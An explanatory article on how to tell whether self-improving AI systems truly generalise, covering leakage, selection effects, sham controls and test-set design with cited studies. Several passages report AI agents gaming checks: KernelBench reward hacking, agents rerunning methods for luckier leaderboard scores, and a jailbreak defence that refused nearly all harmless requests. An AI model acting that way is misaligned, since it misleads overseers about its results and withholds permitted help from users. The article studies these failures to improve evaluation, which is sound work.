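| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a long file | 10% | 30% |
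| Baseline | 45% | 35% |
| Final score | 50% | 50% |
| Gain | +5 points | +15 points |

D is +10 points, and the comparison has no flaw. The agent found a general repair through the few training tasks that exposed the fault, and the repair raised the score more on the held-out set because the fault was more common there.

If a fault affects a share f of the training tasks and f′ of the held-out tasks, and the repair rescues a share r of the affected tasks in both sets, then

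D = r(f′ − f)

This is the composition formula for enriched leakage, with the share of tasks affected by the fault replacing the share that follow a familiar template. If 10% of the training tasks and 30% of the held-out tasks followed familiar templates, and the system gained 50 points on those tasks and nothing elsewhere, the overall gains would again be 5 and 15 points. The two gains alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is leakage or a general repair.

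The baselines provide some evidence but can't rule out leakage. In this example, the held-out score starts 10 points below the training score and ends level with it, as it should if the fault was the only difference between the sets. But a model that had memorised the answers to some held-out tasks would also start low and catch up if it had at first submitted them in a format the scorer rejects.

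An evaluator can get better evidence by searching the baseline's logs for tasks where the fault occurred and checking whether the gain is concentrated there. The evaluator can also restore the old file reader in the final version and leave every other edit in place. If the gains came from the new file reader, they should disappear from both sets.

How common a fault is depends on the model as well as the tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after training on the same mathematics data, a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model changed in opposite directions in their performance on many tasks outside mathematics. Training can also introduce a fault that appears across tasks. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a base model trained on code formatted its answers inconsistently on other tasks, so the scorer had more difficulty extracting the correct ones.

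### AIDE² and its four outside benchmarks

A possible case of real transfer is AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI and described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a measurable result, such as a trained model's accuracy. It sees a public score after each attempt and submits one solution when its fixed budget runs out. The system then scores that solution on private data the agent never sees. The agent's grade is its average private score over a set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms and harness design.

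In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best agent. If the rewrite earns a higher grade, the next round starts from it. The inner loop always ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer loop on Claude Opus 4.7, so only the harness changed.

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

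The private scores made selection stricter. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current version on the public score. But because the private scores decided which versions were kept, the selection tasks count as a training set, and selection somewhat inflates the rise of 0.075. Part of the rise may also come from a repaired grader. One task's scoring script failed every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final version included a patch for this.

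Srikanth and colleagues then tested two of the improved versions, numbered 47 and 85 after the steps that produced them, on four benchmarks not used in selection. The scores below include one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
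| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Unlike the first three benchmarks, WeatherBench 2 does not resemble the kinds of task used for selection. The agent had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, and its score was the increase in forecast skill over the unmodified core. Version 85 scored three times as high as the starting agent.

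### How strong the evidence for transfer is

The best evidence for real transfer on WeatherBench 2 is that both improved versions arrived at the same family of changes to the model's numerics in every run and scored almost the same each time. The starting agent and Weco's own agent reached a comparable solution at most once in three runs.

A plausible general repair could explain this. The starting agent put the code and output of every previous attempt into its prompts, so they grew throughout the search. Version 85 used a short summary instead. By the end of a run, version 85's typical prompt was about one seventh as long as the starting agent's on MLE-Bench, and less than one fortieth as long on the other three benchmarks. On benchmarks with a cost limit, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. In five of the starting agent's 54 FML-Bench runs, prompts also failed because they exceeded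 the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). This never happened to version 85.

Version 85 also has a new search policy, which divides its attempts among five strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far. The team did not test the changes separately and considers it unclear which parts of the new agent are responsible for its performance.

The weather result rests on one task and three runs per agent. Version 85's gain of 0.531 is about 2.6 standard errors, but with so few runs a t-test gives p ≈ 0.12. Counting successes doesn't give stronger evidence. If all six runs of the improved versions found the good solution and two of the starting agent's three runs did not, the probability of both failures falling among the starting agent's runs by chance is 1 in 12. The gains on the other benchmarks are smaller in relative terms but better established,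 at about 7 standard errors on ALE-Bench and 3.5 on each of the other two.

Another possible explanation for the convergence on one solution is that the task has one well-known answer, which the language model had already stored and the new harness retrieved more reliably. Better retrieval would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the system can do unfamiliar research.

D cannot be calculated here because a selection grade, a contest rating, a percentile and an increase in forecast skill have no common unit. The agents also had different models and budgets across benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $15 per run on WeatherBench 2, but Gemini 3 Flash and $5 per run on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench. Comparisons between agents on the same benchmark are still fair because all four had the same model and limits.

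Weco also developed the system, the production agent it competed with and the weather task, and ran the evaluations. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints. The production agent is also an uneven baseline, since it scored slightly below the stripped-down starting agent on ALE-Bench. The results are good evidence that this harness helps beyond the tasks used to select it, but they do not establish that it helps more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

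Srikanth and colleagues also tested version 47 at improving agents, a job the loop had not selected for. They had it control the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared it with their production agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the comparison inconclusive.

### Matching tasks by difficulty

To check whether the held-out set is simply more responsive, an evaluator can compare tasks of similar difficulty:

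1. Run the unimproved system several times on every task in both sets.
2. Group the tasks by success rate, for example 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
3. Use separate baseline runs to calculate the gain within each group.
4. Average the held-out gains using the training set's mix of groups.

Suppose hard tasks gain 5 points and medium tasks gain 20 in both sets. The training set is 60% hard and the held-out set is 30% hard, and the rest are medium. The training gain is 11 points and the held-out gain is 15.5, so D is +4.5. Reweighting the held-out tasks to 60% hard lowers their gain to 11 points and D to zero. If some of the difference remained after reweighting, the mix of difficulties could not fully explain it.

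Step 3 needs separate runs because a task that fails by bad luck in step 1 will look hard, and then seem to improve when the luck changes. Several runs per task also matter because noisy estimates can lead to the wrong tasks being matched, as happened in the ImageNet replication that *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* re-examined. Success rates from other models of different ability can also help check whether the groups are comparable.

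Grouping problems by subject alone can miss the reason for a gain. In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), training on mathematics improved results on programming problems, and vice versa. Earlier work had attributed such transfer to the mathematical content of some programming problems. The 2025 paper's comparison of individual problems suggested that the gains were more closely related to difficulty than to topic.

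Matching tasks on difficulty can fail to separate real transfer from leakage when some tasks are hard because of a repairable fault. In the file-reading example, many held-out tasks look hard because of a fault that the new reader fixes, while hard training tasks may be hard for other reasons. D would then stay positive after matching, as it would with leakage.

### Removing near-duplicates and writing fresh tasks

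The next check is for shared material. An evaluator first decides what makes two tasks related, such as a shared template, repository or source document. They should decide this before anyone looks at which tasks improved, because removing the tasks with the largest gains would lower D whatever its cause. The evaluator then removes the related tasks from both sets and recalculates both baselines and both final scores on the rest.

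In the earlier leakage example, where D was +8.75, removing the template tasks leaves a gain of 5 points on both sets and a D of zero. If removing such tasks barely changes D, the templates were not the cause. This check cannot detect answers the model memorised before the run, because the training tasks contain no trace of them.

Altered versions of the held-out tasks, such as the same questions with new numbers, can expose memorised answers, but not memorised templates or saved scripts that need only a new filename. To catch these, the evaluator has to write tasks with a different structure after the system's final version is frozen. The unimproved system has to attempt the new tasks too, because otherwise a difference in their difficulty could be mistaken for a change in the gain.

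Another change is to keep the task but check the result in realistic use. Srikanth and colleagues did this with KernelBench, where agents write faster routines for graphics processors. The agent could see how fast a routine ran in an isolated test, and the researchers then used the same routine in training a real neural network. They counted a routine as reward hacking if its speedup passed a small threshold in the isolated test but the routine then crashed or kept less than half of that speedup in training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for version 85, or from about 21 of 38 cases to 12. The new harness seems to produce fewer speedups that fail in real use, although 38 cases is a small sample.

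### Running a sham improvement

A sham improvement is a run of the same loop with feedback that carries no useful information. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it shows how much of the gain comes from extra attempts, selection or a change of answer format. Suppose the real run gains 12 points on training tasks and 20 on held-out tasks, while the sham gains 3 and 13. Subtracting the sham leaves 9 and 7 points, so D falls from +8 to −2. The held-out advantage came from something that needed no information about the tasks, like the MATH-500 gain from coin-toss rewards.

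The sham has to resemble the real run in everything except the information. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes a careful example, in which language models wrote inputs to expose faults in programs and received feedback on which faults their earlier inputs had found. The sham used the same prompt, number of rounds and length of history, and reported the same number of detected faults, but randomly reassigned the inputs and fault labels. Real feedback might also yield more usable inputs, so the researchers added an analysis that kept equal numbers of valid inputs from each version. The final comparison used 138 held-out tasks.

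Another useful control is blind resampling, in which the model makes the same number of new attempts without feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested several kinds of feedback on small code models repairing their own programs, and none did better than blind resampling. Having the model judge its own work also did no better than random selection. A larger sample might still have shown a small benefit.

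The result of a sham comparison can also depend on which parts of a loop the model can edit. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model could edit both a predictor for laboratory assays and the rule for choosing which samples to label next. When it could edit both, it did no better than random edits (a difference of −0.008 on a transformed correlation scale, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.018). When it could edit only the predictor and samples were chosen at random, it outperformed no edits by 0.043 and did better on 31 of 36 assays. Poor edits to one part of a loop can therefore hide the benefit of useful edits to another.

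If a sham run produces a gain, the evaluator can remove parts of the input until the gain disappears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* did this by training a model with random rewards on one of five kinds of text: real school mathematics questions, the same questions with their words shuffled, unrelated questions, random tokens inside the usual mathematics prompt, or an entirely random prompt. The model still improved greatly with random tokens inside the mathematics prompt, which suggests that the prompt mattered more than the questions.

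Even if the real run gains more than the sham, the difference can still come from leakage, because leaked answers are useful information. The sham also needs the same selection procedure as the real run. Making random edits and selecting among them by their actual scores tests whether the system's choice of edits matters. To measure what the whole loop achieves without information, the evaluator must also randomise the scores used for selection.

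### Testing on harder tasks

If the held-out gain was larger because the tasks were easy to improve on, it should shrink on harder tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved results in mathematics and programming, but much less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench than on easier benchmarks in the same two fields.

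A smaller gain does not by itself mean that transfer failed. In the logistic model, raising ability from 0 to 1 adds 23.1 points on tasks of difficulty 0 but only 2.9 on tasks of difficulty 4, where the score rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. The evaluator should compare the drop in gain with the drop the logistic model predicts, or include enough moderately harder tasks to avoid scores near zero.

The prediction can reverse for a general repair if harder tasks trigger the fault more often. Long searches in AIDE² are an example. When Srikanth and colleagues raised the budget on ALE-Bench from $5 to $20 per run, the starting agent's prompts outgrew the context window in 48 runs. Version 85 had no such failures. An evaluator could test for this kind of repair by varying the search length on the same problem and checking whether the gain grows with it.

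### Swapping the roles of the two sets

The checks so far always train on the same set. Swapping the training and held-out sets shows whether the larger gain appears on one particular set of tasks or on whichever set the evaluator holds out. Two copies of the unimproved system run the same loop, one on set A and the other on set B. The evaluator then freezes both final versions and tests each on both sets.

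| | Gain on A | Gain on B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 10 points | 15 points | +5 |
| Trained on B | 8 points | 18 points | −10 |

Set B gains 5 points more than A when the system trains on A, and 10 points more when it trains on B. On average, B yields 7.5 points more whatever its role. Training on a set adds 2 points for A (10 instead of 8) and 3 for B (18 instead of 15), or 2.5 on average. These two effects reproduce both results:

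- trained on A: D = 7.5 − 2.5 = +5
- trained on B: D = −7.5 − 2.5 = −10

The system lost 2.5 points on tasks it had not practised. B's greater responsiveness hid this overfitting by raising the original D to +5, which looked like more than full transfer. In general, the overfitting estimate is minus the average of the two values of D.

The estimate is sensitive to noise. If each D had the standard error of 4.4 points from the earlier example and their errors were independent, the estimate of 2.5 would have a standard error of about 3.1, so trusting it would take several runs in each direction. Each copy must also start from the same baseline, not from the other's final version, because further training in one domain can lower the score in another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Domains Interact* that a model's science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4% when they trained it further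 on mathematics.

They also examined transfer between subjects by training Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics and science, then testing it on MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mathematics | 25.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Trained on science | 20.8 points | 27.3 points |

By the same calculation, MATH-500 gains about 5 points more than GPQA whatever the training subject, and training on the matching subject adds about 12, an average of 4.9 points in mathematics and 18.3 in science. Even training on logic raised MATH-500 by 24.2 points, and training on puzzles raised it by 18.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any further training could bring out what it had learned.

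Noise in the baselines can distort such a comparison. Each run started from the same model, yet the first recorded MATH-500 score ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. Logic training finished 2 points below science training but showed a gain 3.4 points larger, because its recorded baseline was lower. Measuring one shared baseline several times would avoid this.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reports a partial swap. The researchers added about half of their 2,000 new images to the original training set, retrained a network and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the added images. They took these small gains as evidence against a large difference between the old and new images, but the evidence is weak because the added images were only about 2% of the training data and the standard error on each test half was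 about 1.1 points.

### What each explanation predicts

The next table covers the case where D was positive with A as the training set and B as the held-out set. "Selection" means choosing the final version by its held-out score.

| Check | Easier test set | Familiar templates | Stored answers | Selection | General repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match difficulty | D disappears | D remains | D remains | D remains | D usually remains |
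| Remove shared templates from both sets | D remains | D disappears | D remains | D remains | D remains |
| Use fresh tasks with new templates | D remains if they are as responsive | D disappears | D disappears | D disappears | D remains if the fault is as common |
| Run a sham | Little gain | Little gain | May reproduce D | Reproduces D | Little gain if the repair needs feedback |
| Use harder fresh tasks | D shrinks | D disappears | D disappears | D disappears | D remains or grows if the fault still occurs |
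| Swap roles | B gains more in both roles | B gains more in both roles | B gains more in both roles | Whichever set is held out gains more | B gains more in both roles |

"Disappears" means D returns to the zero or slightly negative value expected from a fair split. These are only tendencies, because several causes can operate at once and any result can be too noisy to interpret.

The swap is good at detecting selection on held-out scores, which makes D positive in both directions. Unequal measurement can also make D positive in both directions if the evaluator always treats the training set differently. But if B gains more in both roles, the swap cannot show whether B is easier, contaminated or more affected by a fault.

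Fresh tasks can separate a general repair from leakage, but D could also disappear on them because it was due to chance, so the original test for noise is still needed. If D remains, the fresh tasks may simply be as easy to improve on as the old held-out set, so the evaluator also has to match their difficulty to that of the training tasks.

If a sham reproduces D, D could come from stored answers or from a real repair that needs no feedback, such as a better answer format. Fresh tasks can distinguish the two, because only a better format should still help on them.

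Sometimes the gain from familiar templates cannot be separated from the gain from general repairs, even in principle. If an agent learns a debugging procedure that works on one family of programs, removing that family from the training and held-out sets will remove the gain. Whether the gain was leakage or transfer depends on the claim. It is transfer if the claim concerns new bugs in that family, but it is weak evidence of improvement on other programs.

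## Choosing the test distribution for a self-improving system

Before choosing test tasks, an evaluator has to decide what the system is supposed to have become better at. For the spreadsheet agent from the first section, at least four claims are possible, and each needs its own test set:

| Claim | Test set |
|---|---|
| It does these 100 tasks better | The same 100 tasks, in new runs |
| It does new tasks of the same kind better | Tasks held out at random from the same source |
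| It does harder tasks of the same kind better | The same kind of task at a higher difficulty |
| It does other kinds of work better | Several benchmarks from other domains |

Sometimes it is enough to show that a system has improved on its training tasks. If a company needs the same 100 reports every month, it may not care whether the agent could produce others. The training tasks are then the right test, but the evaluator should still run the final version on them again, because the score used to select it overstates its ability.

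The broadest claim needs separate results for each domain, because one domain can dominate an average. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) let agents rewrite their own harness using tasks from five benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average gain was 5.0 points on held-out tasks from those benchmarks and 12.5 points on five other benchmarks.

The larger average gain in unfamiliar domains comes mostly from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which contributed 11.2 of the 12.5 points. It involves searching a large collection of documents, and the starting harness often crashed there because it passed very long search results to the model in full. The new harness shortened them, and the score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The repair is useful, but these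 results support a claim about tasks with very long outputs, not about unfamiliar domains in general.

### Splitting by source and difficulty

An in-distribution test set should differ from the training set only by chance. If the claim is about unfamiliar sources, such as new code repositories, the evaluator should hold out whole sources, as the project on live recordings showed.

With few repositories, a random split can easily put most of the hard ones on the same side. Pairing them first reduces this risk:

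1. Run the unimproved system several times on tasks from every repository.
2. Rank the repositories by success rate and pair each with its neighbour.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which repository goes into the training set.
4. Measure the baselines for the gains in separate runs.

This balances the mix of easy and hard repositories as well as the average.

In the Hard chess condition of *Agent Plasticity*, agents trained against the chess engine Stockfish at skill levels 1 to 8, but the in-distribution test used only levels 3 to 8. The average opponent was stronger in the test (level 5.5 instead of 4.5), so part of any difference between training and test gains could come from the stronger opponents. Leaving out the training games at levels 1 and 2 would remove this small mismatch. The Easy condition used levels 2 to 5 for both training and testing.

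### Fresh tasks, room to improve and isolation

Tasks that did not exist when the final version was frozen cannot have leaked to it. A company testing a coding agent could use bugs that its customers report after the freeze date. As with any fresh tasks, the unimproved system has to attempt them too.

*Agent Plasticity* tested six agents on NetHack, a long dungeon game. Each agent played ten new games at each of 41 checkpoints. Each game was scored before the agent learned from it, so every test game was unseen. However, the initial version of each agent did not play the later games, so a rising score could partly mean that those games were easier. Comparing the agents helps, because all six played the same games. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 points to about 6,000 while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 to 420, so easier games are unlikely to explain all of Opus 5.5's rise.

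Generated tasks are easy to replace and often have adjustable difficulty. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, the mine-finding game Sweepmine ranges from a 5×5 board with 3 mines to a 9×9 board with 15. But a new random seed does not guarantee a new task. The benchmark's duplicate check also compares seeds, so two identical boards with different seeds would count as different tasks. An evaluator should compare only the finished boards.

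The baseline score on the test set should also be low enough to leave room for gains and high enough for an improvement to show. Under the logistic model, an improvement that raises a score from 20% to about 40% would raise a score of 2% to only about 5%. If the evaluator used 200 tasks and ignored the pairing of results, the first gain would be more than four standard errors above zero and the second less than two.

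Difficulty labels do not ensure that scores have room to rise and fall. On the Minecraft tasks in *SelfImprove-Bench*, the unimproved agent of the method AHE scored 0.505 on the medium tasks and the maximum, 1.000, on the hard ones. Its score on the hard tasks could not rise, and after self-improvement it fell to 0.600. The unimproved agents of the other two methods scored zero on the same hard tasks. Running the unimproved agents before finalising the test set would reveal baseline scores at either limit.

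Finally, the system should have no access to the test data. Xu placed the reference answers and grading tests in the environment only after the agent had finished a task, then used a script to search the logs for signs of cheating. The people who decide when to stop the run or which version to keep should not see the test results either.

### Finding out where an improvement stops

Suppose the spreadsheet agent gains 20 points on its training tasks and nothing on harder ones. It may have overfitted to the training tasks, or it may have learned something that works only at the original difficulty. Testing it on held-out tasks from the training distribution can distinguish these cases. If it gains nothing there either, it has probably overfitted and needs more varied training tasks or stricter selection. If it gains 15 points, either what it learned doesn't transfer to harder tasks, or its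 baseline on those tasks is too low for an improvement to show.

*Agent Plasticity* tested each board-game agent at 21 checkpoints, both against opponents as strong as those in training and against stronger ones. Between checkpoints, the agent could revise the programs and notes it carried into later games.

In Go on a 5×5 board, Claude Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% against opponents of the training strength and from 0% to 50% against the stronger one. Across the models, gains against stronger opponents were usually smaller or less consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 40% to between 10% and 25% even against opponents of the training strength. An evaluator who tested it only against the strongest opponent could have wrongly blamed its poor results on the opponent's strength.

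The pattern was reversed in Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 37.5 points against opponents of the training strength (40.0% to 77.5%) and 50.0 points against a stronger opponent with a larger search budget (28.1% to 78.1%). The second range contains the first, so the second gain would be larger on any scale that kept the scores in the same order. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 40 and 32 games. At those sizes, if the scores are independent, the 12.5-point difference between the gains has a standard error of about 15 points. The agent's final scores were also nearly equal, so the stronger opponent may have been only slightly harder to beat on such a small board.

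The chess results come from even fewer games. In the Hard condition, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints. Its baseline came from only 12 games, so the 35.8-point gain has a standard error of up to about 15 points. Averaging several late checkpoints reduces the noise in the final score but not in the baseline.

Testing at every checkpoint also shows when something went wrong. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until an error in one of its own tools made its score fall sharply at the final checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the improvement.

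### Larger logic puzzles

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. The difficulty is easy to vary because each additional person doubles the number of combinations. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on 800 puzzles with two to eight.

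Without being given the correct answers, each model wrote several solutions to a puzzle and judged each solution several times. In the run shown below, the team used a solution as a good example if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", and as a bad example if at least 60% were "incorrect". It then trained the model to prefer the good examples. For comparison, the team trained another copy of the model using correct answers instead of verdicts.

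| Puzzle size | Gemma 3 4B before training | Trained on its own verdicts | Trained with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 people | 62.0% | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| 4–5 people | 31.0% | 45.4% | 52.6% |
| 6–8 people | 10.3% | 17.5% | 21.4% |

Trained with its own verdicts, the model gained 8.9 points on the smallest puzzles, 14.4 on the middle group and 7.2 on the largest. The smaller gain on the largest puzzles does not necessarily mean weak transfer, because they started near the bottom of the scale, where the same rise in log-odds adds fewer points. If log-odds had risen on every size by as much as on the smallest puzzles, the middle group would have gained 9.2 points and the largest 4.3. Measured in log-odds, the model therefore improved more on puzzles larger than any it had trained on than on the smallest ones. All three measured gains are held-out gains, so they do not give a value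 for D.

How far this supports a claim about harder tasks depends on how the evaluator counts success. In their slides for *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Rashtchian, Qi and colleagues report that single-attempt accuracy across all sizes rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds of training. The share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

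Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that training made the model more confident without improving its out-of-distribution generalisation. The scores by puzzle size don't fully support this, since single-attempt accuracy clearly rose on the larger puzzles. The two results are consistent if the model became more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally, including some large ones. To claim that a system can now solve tasks it couldn't before, an evaluator would also need to show an increase in the best-of-32 score.

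### Harder and different games

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, gains became less common as the tests moved further from the training games. Of 18 combinations of game and method, 16 improved on new instances of the same difficulty (G1), 14 on harder ones (G2), and nine on a different game that tests the same main ability (G3).

The researchers also report that the ranking of methods can reverse on harder tasks. On Farm, a crop-planning game, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE at the training difficulty but behind it on harder farms:

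| | Same difficulty | Harder farms |
|---|---|---|
| AHE | 1.105 → 1.080 | 1.073 → 1.069 |
| HyperAgents | 1.048 → 1.179 | 0.857 → 0.942 |

HyperAgents improved on both sets, while AHE declined slightly on both. AHE finished ahead on the harder farms only because its agent was already much better at them before self-improvement. AHE's agent is the better choice for running a harder farm, but the results are not evidence that AHE's self-improvement transfers better.

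In the maze game Astray, two systems' gains reversed order between the standard and hard mazes. HyperAgents gained the most on the standard mazes (0.400 to 0.520) but got slightly worse on the hard ones (0.244 to 0.222), where AHE improved from 0.222 to 0.378. There were only five test mazes, so this could easily be noise.

Transfer between games also depended on direction. With all three methods, agents trained on Hero, a game of inferring hidden rules, improved on Sweepmine by 0.100 to 0.178, while agents trained on Sweepmine got slightly worse at Hero. An evaluator who tested only one direction could conclude that reasoning skills transfer between games or that they do not, depending on the direction chosen.

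For games that test a different ability (G4), the researchers report results only for HyperAgents, and five of eight transfers were positive. The agent trained on Farm scored higher on Hero than the agent trained on Hero itself, but that score was easy to beat because training on Hero had lowered it from 0.100 to 0.085.

### Anthropic's hidden benchmarks and separate audit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used several layers of tests to study whether AI agents could find ways to train known faults out of language models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

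For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They surveyed earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents could see one another's results on a leaderboard. The testing problem is the same as for a self-improving system because the scores guided the agents' next attempts, even though they were changing another model.

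Each score combined three to five benchmarks. The evaluator calculated the share of the headroom closed on each benchmark and took the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n values. A method that closes 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scores zero, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%. An ordinary average would rank the first method higher, at 53%.

The researchers used a benchmark only if the target model's baseline score was between 5% and 90%. A lower score might mean that the model lacked some basic ability, and a higher one would leave little room to improve. They also required at least 25 independently graded items, and the average benchmark had about 200.

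Each fault also had a hidden benchmark that the agents did not optimise. For power seeking, it was a set of text-adventure games left out of the optimised benchmark. For hallucination, it was a different dataset. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads, it tested an agent using tools. The hidden benchmarks therefore tested how well improvements generalised over different ranges, from new games in the same collection to a new kind of task.

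The hidden data was in a user account that the agents had no permission to read. The agents submitted trained models and received only aggregate scores on the optimised benchmarks. But this isolation was incomplete because the hidden benchmarks came from published work and the agents could search the web, so a monitoring model checked their code for benchmark data before each training run.

Isolating the data also did not stop the agents from exploiting noise in the scores. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

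For every fault, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect there and each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The leaderboard rankings did not depend on the hidden scores, so the benchmark was still held out for this comparison.

Chen and colleagues then chose one method per fault for further tests. They took the leading methods on each leaderboard and picked the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark, which turned that benchmark into a validation set.

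The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool, for the final test. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers had not used Petri scores to choose their methods. Models trained with these methods behaved better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length, and the improvement also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

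Petri was no longer independent in another experiment, where a Claude Sonnet 5 agent used Petri scores to guide the training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score of 65% was close to the released model's 72%, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation than the earlier audits because the agent was optimising for Petri scores.

The researchers also used Petri to check whether a better leaderboard position meant better behaviour. They audited four methods for each of two faults. Lower scores are safer:

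| | Untrained | Near the bottom | Near the middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard already achieved most of the benefit. The method near the bottom made deception worse despite its positive score on the optimised benchmarks. Because there were so few methods, the researchers leave open whether further optimisation stops helping.

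### Training on one benchmark instead of several

To find out whether optimising several benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training.

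Selection inflation is too small to explain a difference of 69 to 83 points on benchmarks of this size. The agents had not seen the test items either, so the method probably relied on a feature shared by the whole benchmark, such as its format or type of attack. New items in that format might well have shown a large gain too, and the problem appeared only on a different benchmark.

In a larger repeat using jailbreaks, each of three teams of eight agents optimised one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

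One shortcut was to refuse almost everything, which protects a model against jailbreaks but makes it useless. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, against a required minimum of 58%. A test set therefore also needs tasks on which the easiest way to raise the main score would hurt performance.

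Variety also mattered within a single game. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, HyperAgents scored 1.433 on new Combat battles after training on varied battles of medium difficulty, but only 0.772 after training on one battle repeatedly. Making the training battles harder did not improve scores on hard test battles, which were 1.314 after training on varied medium battles, 1.195 after mixed difficulty and 1.080 after gradually increasing difficulty.

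### When a narrow improvement is enough

Testing on tasks that are harder than the training tasks, or less like them, can lead a developer to discard useful improvements. If an agent gets better at handling one company's invoices and no better at anything else, that company may still want the new version.

If the agent doesn't improve on distant tasks, that is evidence only against claims that cover those tasks. An in-distribution test set is enough to show that the agent handles new invoices better. It would be wrong to reject the agent for not improving at other work, or to advertise its progress on invoices as a general improvement.

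Distant tests are still useful when the claim is narrow, because they can reveal harm elsewhere. Xu continued improving the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes tasks with images and video. Its score on those multimodal tasks rose by 10.4 points, but its average on the five original benchmarks fell by 2.7. Its score on GAIA2, one of the five, fell from 47% to 38% because a new rule made one category of tasks impossible to complete. The process had replayed some old tasks to prevent such damage, but none of the tasks replayed for that update happened to come from this category.

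A check that is too coarse can also miss harm. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in general ability. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because with 200 prompts the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, although the results are not independent because the methods shared five base models and the same prompts.

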